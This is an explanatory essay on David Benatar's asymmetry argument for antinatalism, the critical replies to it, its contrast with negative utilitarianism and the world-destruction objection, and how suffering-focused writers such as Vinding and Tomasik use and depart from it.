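# David Benatar's antinatalism in suffering-focused ethics and effective altruism

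## Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm

David Benatar is a South African philosopher from the University of Cape Town. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argued that coming into existence always harms the person who comes into existence, and that people should therefore stop having children.

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring new people (or any sentient beings) into existence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Benatar's best-known argument for it as "philanthropic", meaning that it is based on harm to the individuals whom parents create. According to the University of Cape Town's page for the book, Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* concludes, among other things, that procreation is always wrong and that it would be better if no new people came into existence and humanity therefore died out.

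Proponents of suffering-focused ethics and effective altruists, two overlapping groups, have had to evaluate Benatar's argument. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give foremost priority to preventing suffering, so its proponents may seem close to accepting his conclusion already. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, so they need to know whether adding happy people to the world is good at all.

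### The asymmetry between pain and pleasure

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), a long reply to critics, restates the four claims on which the argument rests:

1. Pain is bad when it is present.
2. Pleasure is good when it is present.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody is there to enjoy it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless there is somebody whom the absence deprives.

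Benatar uses pain and pleasure as examples of harms and benefits in general. Hardly anyone disputes that the presence of pain is bad and the presence of pleasure is good. The controversial claims, which make up Benatar's asymmetry, are that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

Now take a possible person, X, and compare a world in which X exists with a world in which X never does.

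| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar compares a scenario in which a person, X, exists with one in which X never exists. In terms of pain, he argues, never existing has an advantage, because the absence of pain is better than its presence. Existing has no matching advantage in terms of pleasure. X's pleasures are good for X, but if X never exists, nobody is deprived of them. Benatar concludes that existing is worse for X than never existing, since it has a disadvantage and no advantage.

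Benatar regards both absences in the right-hand column as neutral in themselves. By "good" he means better than the pain X would have felt, and by "not bad" he means no worse than the pleasure X would have felt. He judges the absence of pain by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed, and does not suppose that a non-existent person enjoys it.

Suppose Nora loves her work, has a long and happy marriage, and dies in her sleep at ninety. The only pain she ever feels is from breaking her wrist at eleven. Most people would call her lucky, but on Benatar's comparison, coming into existence still harmed her. If she had never existed, there would have been no broken wrist, which is better. There would also have been no marriage and no work, but nobody would have been deprived of them. Although the harm is tiny, another fifty years of joy would not remove it.

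A natural objection is that Nora's joys outweigh the pain in her wrist. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz pressed a version of this, arguing that even if we grant the asymmetry, we need to know how large the goods and bads are before we reach a verdict. Suppose we score Nora's pain at −1 and her pleasures at +1,000, and score her never existing at +1 for the absent pain and 0 for the absent pleasure. Existing then totals 999, and never existing totals 1. Benatar's answer to this kind of scoring is that the zero is a mistake. Scoring the absent pleasure at 0 against +1,000 makes the pleasure an advantage over its absence, which contradicts the fourth claim as he means it.

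The answer is consistent, but it requires the fourth claim to mean that a thousand units of pleasure are no improvement on nothing. That is much harder to accept than the claim that nobody suffers from the absence of pleasures that a person who never existed would have had. Even if we accept the stronger claim, the verdict on Nora's whole life follows only if a change made up of one bad part and one neutral part is bad overall. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes this assumption, known as the decomposition principle.

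Benatar illustrates his point with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy lacks the capacity for quick recovery but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick but gives Sick no advantage over Healthy, who doesn't need it. Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is good only as a means to health, whereas pleasure is good in itself, and that the absence of something good in itself is always worse than its presence. Benatar replies that "pleasure is intrinsically good" is ambiguous. It can mean that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, which he accepts, or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have pleasure, which he rejects. He imagines "shmersons", possible creatures who would get a lot of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and asks whether the world is really worse for lacking them.

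Probably not, though some of the example's force comes from how silly the pleasure is. The analogy also has a weakness that the shmersons do not fix. Quick recovery can at best undo the damage of an illness, while the joys in a life like Nora's far more than make up for a broken wrist. But Benatar does not need the analogy as a proof, since he offers it mainly to illustrate an asymmetry he has argued for on other grounds.

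If Nora's life contained no pain at all, not even the broken wrist, never existing would lose its only advantage, because there would be no pain for her to avoid. Her pleasures would still give existence no advantage, so her life would be neither a harm nor a benefit to her. Even ninety years of unbroken joy would not make her better off than if she had never existed. Benatar accepts that we might call such perfect lives worth starting, in the limited sense that they would not be a harm. He can still say that coming into existence is "always" a harm because no actual life is free of pain.

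Benatar concedes that the asymmetry is not enough to establish antinatalism, because it does not show how great the harm of coming into existence is. He argues separately that the harm is serious because the quality of actual human lives is poor.

### Four judgements and what explains them

Why accept the asymmetry? Benatar calls it a fundamental moral truth, and suspects that most people accept it until they see where it leads. He also argues that it is the best explanation of four judgements that people widely share:

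- We have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives, but no duty to create people who would lead happy ones.
- It is strange to give the benefit to a future child as a reason for having that child, but not strange to give the child's future suffering as a reason against.
- Parents can regret, for the child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but nobody can regret, for the child's sake, having failed to create a happy one.
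- We are rightly sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we need not mourn the happy people who are missing from uninhabited islands and planets.

Benatar gives the same explanation each time. The suffering in a possible life counts against it because the absence of that suffering would be better, but the happiness does not count in its favour because the absence of that happiness would be no worse.

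This support weakens if another principle explains the judgements just as well, and several philosophers have proposed one. Metz suggests that it is permissible to start a life if and only if the life would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this restates the judgement about duties without explaining it, and that Metz does not explain the one about distant planets.

Rivka Weinberg argues that interests depend on existence, and that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. Parents who create an unhappy child set back somebody's interests, while parents who decline to create a happy child set back nobody's. Benatar points out that Weinberg considers only what happens when people breach a duty. The pattern reverses when they fulfil it, because parents who create the happy child advance somebody's interests and parents who refrain from creating the unhappy child advance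 nobody's. Weinberg needs a reason to look only at the breaches, and Benatar thinks his own asymmetry is the obvious candidate.

David Boonin's proposal is the most elaborate. Boonin values absent pain and absent pleasure symmetrically, each according to how well it would serve the interests of an actual or potential person. He then adds an Actual Persons Principle, under which it is wrong, other things being equal, to make a choice that results in an actual person for whom the choice made things worse. Creating a miserable child violates this principle, but failing to create a happy child does not. Benatar grants that Boonin's proposal explains the judgement about duties, but denies that it explains the other judgements, which are about what is good or bad for people. If absent pleasure is worse than pleasure, as Boonin's symmetrical scheme implies for happy lives, then we have something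 to regret about the empty planets. Benatar also constructs a mirror-image principle, under which it is wrong to fail to make a choice that would result in an actual person for whom things are better, and asks why anybody should prefer Boonin's version.

Benatar's position is stronger than Boonin's on regret and the empty planets. His demand for a deeper reason is less damaging than he makes it look, because he has none for his own asymmetry, which he treats as basic. Everyone in the dispute leaves some difference unexplained. For Benatar it lies in the value of absent pains and pleasures, and for Boonin it lies in our duties. Boonin's choice leaves some common judgements unexplained, but a critic may be willing to give them up. David Spurrett doubts that having a child for the child's sake is strange, and Brill suggests that perhaps we should regret the happy people who were never born.

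Another rival principle is that preventing harm matters more than conferring benefits, at least in decisions about procreation. Benatar welcomes this principle because he thinks lives contain so much harm that it would lead to antinatalism anyway. That conclusion depends on how much more harm matters, since a person could give pain ten times the weight of pleasure and still approve of Nora's birth.

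In 2019 the philosopher Erik Magnusson argued that Benatar's own method undermines the asymmetry. Muusavi's student dissertation defending Benatar, *How not to reject Benatar's asymmetry argument* (2020), explains the objection. Benatar judges absent pain by the interests of the person who would have existed. That person would also have had an interest in pleasure, so by the same test absent pleasure should be bad. Muusavi points to a 2013 reply to earlier objections of this kind, in which Benatar argued that his critics treat the asymmetry as a claim of logic when it is a claim about value. A symmetrical view is coherent, but the question is whether it fits what we value.

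This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the four judgements again. Magnusson, borrowing a remark of Weinberg's, adds that antinatalism may be more counterintuitive than the judgements are intuitive. According to Muusavi, Benatar responds that evolution and a bias towards optimism have distorted our intuitions in favour of having children. But the four judgements are also intuitions about procreation, so distrusting all such intuitions would undermine them too. Benatar needs to distrust some and keep others, and he has some grounds for doing so, since the pressures he describes would be unlikely to produce the belief that there is no duty to create happy people.

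The judgements do not fully support the asymmetry, because they are mostly about whole lives, happy or miserable, while Benatar applies the asymmetry to the separate pains and pleasures within a life. A principle that covered only whole lives would explain the duty not to create miserable people without implying that coming into existence harms Nora.

Philosophers still contest Benatar's inference to the best explanation. Fumitake Yoshizawa published *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism* in Res Publica in April 2025. In *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, Lohmar argues that an asymmetry in how good or bad existence is for the person created cannot explain the asymmetry in our duties. In *David Benatar's Argument from Asymmetry* (2022), Hallich holds that the argument is basically correct but criticises Benatar's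 appeal to the best explanation.

### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, but he denies that it follows that people would do well to stop existing. He thinks "a life worth living" can mean either a life worth starting or a life worth continuing, and that the standard for starting one is much higher.

Benatar applies different standards to starting a life and ending one. He thinks, for example, that the prospect of being born without a limb is enough to make a life not worth starting, but nowhere near enough to make a life worth ending. He argues in *Every Conceivable Harm* that people who exist have interests in continuing to exist, which are usually strong and can override the interest in avoiding harm. Before a person exists, there is no such interest to weigh against the harm. He compares the two standards to those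 of a teacher who measures every essay against a perfect score but sets one threshold for a pass and a higher one for a first.

Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that the asymmetry favours death, since a dead person feels no pain, which is good, and no pleasure, which is not bad if nobody remains to miss it. Benatar replies that death can deprive the person who was alive of the pleasures they would have had, which assumes that death can be bad for the one who dies. Christopher Belshaw objected that if the prospect of some pain is a reason not to start a life, it should also be a reason to end that life while the pain still lies ahead. Benatar answers that this overlooks the interest in continuing to live, which distinguishes ending a life from not starting one.

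Benatar has further reasons for denying that his argument recommends suicide. The worst parts of a life may be decades away or already past, so a person whose life was not worth starting can be entirely rational in continuing it now. Suicide also brings grief to those left behind. Benatar does think suicide is rational and justified more often than most people believe, though not for most people most of the time. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, describes the question of whether he is entitled to go no further than this as unresolved.

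### How the procreation asymmetry differs

Many people who reject Benatar's conclusion accept the procreation asymmetry, a weaker claim that sounds much like his. It holds that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse, while adding a happy life does not make it better. Some philosophers put it in terms of permissibility. *The parent trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025) states it as the view that creating a miserable person is impermissible but failing to create a happy person is permissible, other things being equal. Jan Narveson's slogan for the part about happy lives is that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. Benatar relies on the same contrast against Brill.

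The procreation asymmetry applies to whole lives. We first weigh a life's joys against its pains to decide whether it is happy or miserable, then ask how adding it affects the outcome. Benatar's asymmetry applies to the pains and pleasures themselves, before any such weighing, and he uses it to judge how existence affects the person who exists. The two asymmetries have the same implications for miserable lives but different ones for lives like Nora's.

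| The life | Procreation asymmetry | Benatar's asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Miserable overall | Makes the outcome worse | A harm to the person |
| Happy overall, with some pain | Does not make the outcome better | A harm to the person |
| Happy, with no pain at all | Does not make the outcome better | Neither a harm nor a benefit |

Benatar treats the version about duties as evidence for his own asymmetry, but accepting it does not require accepting his conclusion. A couple can believe that adding another happy person does not make the world better, and still have children they are sure will be happy without thinking that they have harmed them.

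## How Benatar's view differs from negative utilitarianism

Benatar thinks it would be best if nobody had any more children. A negative utilitarian may agree, because negative utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the least suffering, whatever happiness it contains, and people who never exist never suffer. This makes it easy to mistake Benatar for a negative utilitarian, but he has different reasons for his conclusion, and he disagrees with negative utilitarians about killing, death and some births.

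### Popper's proposal and Smart's objection

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines negative utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if it results in a sum of suffering no greater than that of any other available act. The sum covers all sentient beings, including animals, and happiness has no weight. An outcome with 9 units of suffering and no happiness is therefore better than one with 10 units of suffering and a million units of happiness.

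Weaker versions of negative utilitarianism count happiness but give suffering more weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* mentions Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who call themselves members of the "negative utilitarian family" but favour a weak version and have argued against the strict one. From here on, "negative utilitarianism" means the strict version.

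The idea goes back to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper proposed that we should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He was thinking largely of politics. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) notes that he called the fight against suffering a duty, but thought that caring for the happiness of others was a privilege that belonged among close friends. He also had separate principles in favour of tolerance and against tyranny, so he was not strictly a negative utilitarian.

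In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) treated Popper's proposal as a theory in its own right and attacked it. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Using it would reduce suffering, because the people now alive would otherwise go through at least some suffering before they died naturally. A negative utilitarian would have to say that the ruler had a duty to use the weapon, which Smart thought we would surely call wicked. He drew similar conclusions about single murders. The toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh the brief pain of a stabbing, so a negative utilitarian would have to say that the murderer usually does the victim a favour. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already made the argument about destroying the world in 1955, as an objection to his own moral theory.

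Smart's argument has a gap, because the weapon kills only humans, while negative utilitarians count the suffering of every sentient being. Smart suggests that the ruler would be the saviour of the animals too, but doesn't explain how. If humans disappeared, total suffering might rise, because there might be room for more wild animals that suffer and nobody would be left to help them. If the weapon instead ended all sentient life for good, a negative utilitarian would have to approve of using it, unless humans would otherwise have prevented even more suffering elsewhere in the universe.

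### Five cases

The table compares negative utilitarianism with Benatar's view on five cases. In the first three, the act neither causes nor prevents suffering in anyone else.

| Case | Negative utilitarianism | Benatar |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a blissful life with one pinprick | Makes the outcome worse | A tiny harm to the person, which benefits to others could outweigh |
| Creating a life without pain | Makes no difference | Neither a harm nor a benefit to the person |
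| An existing person accepts slight pain for great pleasure | Worse, unless missing the pleasure would hurt more | Can be good for the person |
| Painlessly killing everyone | Right if it minimises total suffering | Wrong without proper justification |
| A birth that adds 10 units of suffering and prevents 100 in others | Better than no birth | Undecided, and permissible at most while humanity is dying out |

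Benatar's asymmetry applies to one person at a time and does not cover how to add up harms across people. A negative utilitarian starts with total suffering and counts a new person only for the suffering their life adds or prevents. Benatar notes that a theory that minimised total unhappiness would also imply his conclusion that the ideal population is zero, and he counts this in the theory's favour. But he objects to treating people as vessels for happiness, because he thinks happiness is valuable only because it is good for the people who have it.

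The life in the pinprick case is like Nora's, so for Benatar creating it is a minuscule harm. A negative utilitarian agrees that creating it adds a pinprick to the world and nothing that could make up for it. Now suppose the child would bring the parents great joy, but they would not suffer without the child. Benatar writes in *Better Never to Have Been* that if all lives were this good, the benefits to other people, including the parents, would easily outweigh the harm of being born. A negative utilitarian cannot count the parents' joy, and could accept the pinprick only if the birth prevented at least as much suffering elsewhere.

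Like Benatar, a negative utilitarian is indifferent about creating a painless life, because doing so doesn't change total suffering. When Benatar considers whether to create someone, he gives that person's pleasures no more weight than a negative utilitarian does.

Unlike negative utilitarians, Benatar thinks pleasure can outweigh pain for people who already exist. Suppose a hiker climbs a mountain, gets a blister that causes 1 unit of pain, and enjoys the view for 100 units of pleasure. For Benatar, the climb can be good for the hiker, who already exists and would have been worse off without the pleasure. A negative utilitarian has to count the climb as a loss, unless staying at home would have caused more than 1 unit of boredom or frustration. It often would, so the disagreement is less visible in everyday life than in theory. Benatar also thinks that beyond a certain threshold of pain,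 no amount of pleasure can compensate.

The two views also differ on painlessly killing everyone, because they disagree about the harm of death and about what we may do to people. For a negative utilitarian, a death is bad only because of the suffering it causes, such as fear beforehand and grief afterwards. If everyone died instantly, there would be no fear or grief. Benatar thinks even a painless death can harm people, because they have an interest in continuing to live.

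In his chapter on population and extinction, Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and live out their lives. He thinks it would be better if humanity died out, and better sooner than later, but he wants it to happen without killing. Killing cuts lives short, which is usually bad for the victims, and a moral agent who kills without proper justification does wrong. He says antinatalists who set out to kill off the species would face all the usual moral objections to killing. He also defends a legal right to reproductive freedom, at least for now, and opposes forced abortion.

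The words "without proper justification" leave Benatar open to a challenge, because on his own view killing everyone would save all future generations from a serious harm. He does not explain in that passage why this could never be enough justification. A believer in strong rights can answer the challenge, but the answer does not come from the asymmetry.

The last case is a child who would suffer 10 units over a lifetime but prevent 100 units of suffering in others. A negative utilitarian would favour this birth because it would reduce total suffering by 90 units. Benatar discusses births of this kind when he asks how humanity should die out. If everyone stopped having children at once, there would eventually be too few younger people to grow food, run hospitals and look after the old. He compares stopping immediately with a gradual decline, in which people keep having children at about 75%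 of the replacement rate. Being born would harm the extra people, but they would make life much less bad for many of those already alive.

Benatar finds two kinds of answer plausible and does not choose between them. The first permits the births if they minimise the total harm that people suffer. The second appeals to a right not to be brought into existence, or to a duty not to create people. If the right is absolute, no reduction in harm to others can justify the birth. If it is weaker, the reduction must be significantly greater than the harm, so causing 10 units of harm to prevent 100 might be justified, but causing 10 to prevent 11 would not be. He is concerned that creating people to make our own lives less bad treats them as mere means.

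Benatar comes closest to negative utilitarianism here, because he takes seriously a rule of minimising total harm. But he would permit such births only temporarily, while humanity was being phased out. He denies that parents today can use this justification, since it would apply only if the population were falling very rapidly or had become very small. A negative utilitarian has no reason to add these conditions.

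### Replies to the world-destruction objection

Critics often use Smart's objection to argue that we should prefer traditional utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise happiness minus suffering. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a parallel problem. Suppose the future would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 200 of suffering, but somebody could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who would have 2,000 units of happiness and 900 of suffering. The balance would rise from 800 to 1,100, so a traditional utilitarian would have to approve if there were no better option. A negative utilitarian would object, because suffering would rise from 200 to 900. A traditional utilitarian would even have to approve of killing everyone in a paradise without suffering, if their replacements would be slightly happier.

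Traditional utilitarians can answer that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in real life, or that people get better results by developing a firm disposition not to kill. Knutsson argues that negative utilitarians can give the same answers because, for example, they too have practical reasons to compromise with people who hold other values. He also thinks killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is less objectionable than killing to make room for happier beings.

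This is a good reply to a traditional utilitarian, but it does not answer someone who rejects both theories and thinks that people have a right not to be killed. In one of Knutsson's own cases, the world has become a paradise except for some mild, brief suffering. The comparison with the police officer is also weak in this case, because killing billions of happy people to prevent such minor suffering is not much like stopping an attacker.

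Knutsson and Vinding argue that the objection applies to far fewer views than people suppose. Someone can give top priority to preventing suffering and also believe in rights or rules that forbid killing. Even a person who thinks nothing is positively good can believe that death is bad for the one who dies, because it frustrates a preference for staying alive, cuts short their projects, or is a harm in itself. A negative utilitarian who counts only felt suffering cannot accept this, but can still want people to stay alive for the sake of those they help. Knutsson and Vinding think such a view may often imply stronger opposition to death than common sense does. But this view favors keeping people alive only as long as their lives prevent more suffering than they contain or cause.

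Unlike Benatar, the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry argues for antinatalism from a form of negative utilitarianism. He proposes minimising frustrated needs instead of only pain. According to *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, a commentary, he expects this change to prevent anyone from using the theory to recommend ending the lives of people who suffer. The change can do so only if killing someone painlessly counts as frustrating their needs, even though nobody is left to feel the frustration. Benatar has to defend a similar assumption about death.

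### Can birth and death both be harms?

Epicurus argued that death cannot be bad for us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist. Benatar appeals to deprivation in reply, but admits that the two sides are at an impasse over whether a person who no longer exists can be deprived of anything. He points out that the risks are unequal, because killing people on the basis of Epicurus's argument would seriously harm them if the argument is wrong, while not having children would not harm the children who are never born, even if Benatar is wrong about birth.

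In *The Human Predicament* (2017), Benatar says that death may also be bad because it annihilates the person. He compares this to destroying a revered painting that is damaged beyond repair, which might be better than leaving it as it is but would still be a loss.

Leak accepts for the sake of argument that deprivation and annihilation can make death bad, but argues that on Benatar's view death would still be better for most people. Whether death deprives someone overall depends on what the rest of their life would have contained. Death is a loss if the total value of that remaining life would have been +100, but it spares them more than it takes away if the total would have been −100. Benatar describes even the best lives as very poor, so Leak infers that the total is negative for most people. Benatar does allow that thinking well of one's life can improve it. In Leak's example, a cheerful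 outlook worth 30 units raises a remaining life from −20 to +10. But this makes only slightly bad lives positive, and Leak takes Benatar to think that most are much worse.

Leak tests the appeal to annihilation with a choice devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm. A person can either postpone death by spending part of their life in a coma, which adds no experiences, or die sooner after enjoying slightly more good things. The second option seems more sensible. Both options end in annihilation, so the example shows only that postponing it matters little. But this may be all Leak needs, because living longer can only postpone annihilation.

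Benatar's best reply is that Leak sets too high a standard by counting a life as worth continuing only if what remains has a total above zero. If the interest in continuing to exist has weight of its own, as Benatar thinks, a life whose remainder totals −20 might still be worth continuing. Leak considers an appeal to this interest too weak to settle the matter without looking at the overall balance.

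Benatar can consistently say that birth and death are both harms. But the worse he makes ordinary lives sound, the stronger the interest in living must be for death to harm most people, and he does not say how strong it is. In *Better Never to Have Been* he claims only that life is not always so bad that death would be a benefit, and leaves open how often it is that bad.

Even if Leak is right about Benatar's view, it does not follow that anyone may kill other people for their own good. Leak argues about what is better or worse for a person and makes no recommendation about how to act. Benatar holds that each person has the authority to judge whether their own life is worth continuing, even if they might judge wrongly.

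## How suffering-focused writers use Benatar and where they part from him

The Center on Long-Term Risk, Magnus Vinding and Brian Tomasik all cite Benatar in their work on reducing suffering, but none of them prioritizes persuading people not to have children. They accept different parts of his argument and mostly disagree with him about what would reduce suffering in practice.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk and the two planets

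The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research organisation that works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. Its essay *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), last updated in 2019, gives four intuitions in favour of making suffering a priority:

- Making existing beings happy is more pressing than creating happy beings.
- No amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering.
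- Happiness consists in the absence of suffering.
- Values other than reducing suffering have diminishing returns.

The Center cites Benatar when discussing the intuition about creating happy beings, which it illustrates with two planets. One is empty, and on the other 1,000 beings live in misery. You can fly to the empty planet and create 1,000,000 happy beings, or fly to the inhabited one and give the 1,000 the means to live happily. Many people would help the 1,000, even though going to the empty planet would produce a thousand times as many happy beings.

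In the reverse case, most people would rather see 1,000 happy beings become miserable than create 1,000,000 miserable ones to keep the first group happy. The Center infers that we care equally about the suffering of existing and possible beings, but more about the happiness of those who already exist.

The example of the two planets does not establish Benatar's asymmetry. People who think that creating happy beings is good, but less urgent than relieving misery, would also fly to the inhabited planet first. If there were time for both trips, someone who is neutral about making happy people would not object to visiting the empty planet afterwards, but Benatar would say that this trip harms every one of the million who ever feels any pain. The Center seems unwilling to accept that conclusion, since it suggests in a footnote that most people would reject a theory on which adding almost perfectly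 happy beings, with tiny amounts of suffering, makes an already happy world worse.

The Center classifies Benatar's antinatalism as a person-affecting view, on which things can be morally bad only if they are bad for someone. This fits his claim that absent pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody, but fits less well with his claim that absent pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it. The Center lists among the difficulties for person-affecting views the question of why badness would require an affected person if goodness does not.

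Benatar's answer, in The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism*, is that his claims concern the value of pain and pleasure for the person whose pain and pleasure they are, "or would be". His view is therefore person-affecting in a broad sense that includes possible people. But calling it person-affecting then does little to explain his asymmetry because, as Magnusson objects, a possible person would have had pleasures as well as pains.

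The Center avoids the difficulty in its own reasoning by treating ethics as finding beings with problems and solving those problems. On this view, we have no reason to fill an empty planet because it has no problems to solve, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the absence of pain there being good.

*More research questions on suffering-focused ethics*, a list of topics the Center now marks as outdated, uses the procreation asymmetry but does not mention Benatar. One of its questions is whether adding very good lives really seems to make an outcome better once we think about it thoroughly. The Center gave this question a priority of 7 out of 10, the highest of the list's five topics. Researchers can work on it without deciding whether an injury such as a broken wrist makes an otherwise happy life a harm.

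### Vinding's weaker asymmetry

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) quotes Benatar's four claims in full and explains why Benatar denies that they imply we would be better off dead. Vinding then tells readers that they need not accept antinatalism and need only believe that, for beings who do not yet exist, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

This weaker belief has large consequences because there may be many future beings. Suppose 10 billion people are alive today and 10 trillion will live later, with the same amount of suffering per person. Even if a future person's suffering counts only a hundredth as much as a living person's, future suffering matters ten times as much in total. Vinding's asymmetry greatly weakens the case for creating happy people, so the size of the future becomes mainly a reason to prevent suffering in it, provided that we can influence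 it. Somebody who cared as much about creating happiness as about preventing suffering might instead conclude that we should fill the future with happy people.

Vinding also changes the asymmetry's subject from pain, which Benatar uses as an example of any harm, to suffering. Vinding defines suffering as an overall bad feeling in a given moment, so a pain that leaves the whole experience agreeable does not count. For Benatar, coming into existence harms a person who has many small pains but never a moment that is bad overall. The restated asymmetry gives us no reason to think so.

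In a footnote, Vinding disagrees with Benatar's focus on human procreation. The disagreement goes back at least to *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* (2015), a short essay in which Vinding argued that negative utilitarians should not aim for extinction. Vinding wrote that humanity has to engage with the world to minimise future suffering and cannot do so by opting out.

### Would fewer human births reduce suffering?

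Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, explains the disagreement more fully using "suspicious convergence". In an example from Lewis (2016), Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver decides that donating to the opera is best for that too. We should be suspicious of his conclusion because it would be a remarkable coincidence if one activity were best for two such different aims. Vinding thinks we should be equally suspicious of the claim that persuading humans not to have children is the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings.

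Vinding also considers the marginal effect of antinatalist advocacy, meaning the difference that one more or one fewer birth would make. Benatar mentions the animals that suffer when humans destroy their habitats. Vinding objects that Benatar counts the harms a human birth causes but not those it prevents. An extra person may reduce the amount of habitat, and with less habitat, fewer wild animals are born, suffer and die.

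The objection is fair if Benatar wants to show that fewer human births would reduce suffering overall. But his main argument is about the harm to the person who comes into existence, and effects on animals do not reduce that harm.

Vinding suggests that antinatalists might achieve more by defending antinatalism for wild animals. Vinding considers this case more important and easier to make than the case for humans, because so many wild animals suffer and die young. The argument would be aimed at people who decide whether to protect habitats or, one day, whether to spread wildlife beyond Earth. Vinding expects this advocacy to carry less risk of increasing animal suffering in the near term. It might also do more to prevent the worst long-term outcomes, such as a future in which humans spread animal life or never try to help wild animals.

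### Tomasik's insect estimate

Vinding's argument about habitats draws on Brian Tomasik, who discusses antinatalism on the website Reducing Suffering. Tomasik agrees with antinatalists that birth is a harm, but his reason differs from Benatar's four claims. He argues that any life may include extreme suffering. Some babies die painfully within days, and some people have unbearable depression all their lives. Tomasik compares birth to roulette, and thinks it wrong to force some people to lose so that others can have good lives.

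By Tomasik's argument, Nora's parents took a terrible risk on her behalf, but she was lucky. If they had known that a broken wrist was the worst that would happen to her, his argument would have given them no reason not to have her, while Benatar's still would have.

At first sight, animals strengthen the case against having children. A typical American eats at least 25 land animals a year, and many more fish and other aquatic animals. But Tomasik points out that most animal suffering happens in the wild, and that humans have probably reduced the number of wild animals. The estimate for insects starts from figures that Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, derives as follows:

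1. There are about 10¹⁸ insects, and human activity has reduced their number by perhaps 10%. This prevents 10¹⁷ insect-years every year, where an insect-year is one insect living for one year.
2. There are about 7 × 10⁹ people, so each of them prevents about 1.4 × 10⁷ (14 million) insect-years a year.
3. Each insect-year contains about 10 painful deaths, and a typical American lives for about 79 years. One American birth may therefore prevent 1.4 × 10⁷ × 10 × 79 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰, or about 11 billion, insect lives and deaths.

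The 10% figure is deliberately cautious. One index of invertebrate populations fell by 45% in forty years, but such an index can exaggerate a decline. Tomasik quotes an example in which 5,000 lions, 500 tigers and 50 bears fall to 4,500, 100 and 5. The average decline across the three species is 60%, but the total number of animals falls by only 17%. Insect traps also mainly catch flying insects, so they may miss stable or growing populations in the soil.

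Tomasik also uses forest loss to estimate roughly that insect numbers have fallen by 6%. Using 6% instead of 10% would reduce the result to about 6.6 billion insects per birth, which hardly affects the argument. It would matter much more if humans had increased insect numbers, because each birth would then add to insect suffering. Tomasik mentions another analysis that finds it unclear whether humanity has reduced animal populations at all, once we weight animals by their sentience. However, *Long run human impact on wild animal suffering*, a speculative analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that humanity probably does reduce wild-animal suffering in the long run, particularly among arthropods.

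The result also depends on how we compare insects with larger animals. If we weight animals by their number of neurons, and assume that a year on a farm is five times as bad as a year in the wild, the suffering of farmed birds and livestock equals that of about 3 × 10¹⁵ wild insects, only 3% of the 10¹⁷ that humans prevent. But if we weight animals by body mass, cattle alone are equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁶ insects, even if a year on a farm is no worse than a year in the wild. Adding pigs, sheep and chickens could then make the harm from human births outweigh the benefit. If insects cannot suffer at all, the 11 billion should be left out of the calculation.

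Another weakness of the estimate is that Tomasik averages humanity's total effect on insects over the number of people. Vinding's question is about the margin, and one extra birth could have a much smaller effect than the average if most of the same land would be farmed or built on anyway.

If the estimate is roughly right, and coming into existence harms insects as well as people, then one human birth harms one person and spares billions of insects the same kind of harm. This is awkward for Benatar. He might permit births that reduce total harm, but only while humanity is dying out, and he could appeal to a person's right not to be brought into existence.

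### Space colonisation and the values of the future

Tomasik does not conclude that people should have more children, because a larger population would probably develop technology faster, including artificial general intelligence and the means to settle space. Humans have reduced animal numbers on Earth, but in space, where there is now almost no life, they might spread wild animals or create vast numbers of artificial minds that can suffer. Suffering on billions of planets for trillions of years could far exceed what habitat loss prevents on Earth.

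Tomasik considers a simple model in which humanity needs a fixed number of human-years of work to develop artificial general intelligence. If that number is a trillion, a population of 10 billion finishes in 100 years and a population of 20 billion in 50. If each human-year prevents the same number of insect-years, both populations prevent the same total by the time they finish. The larger population only brings forward the period in which suffering may multiply. In this model, preventing insect-years is no longer a reason to prefer a larger population, and the argument about space favours a smaller one.

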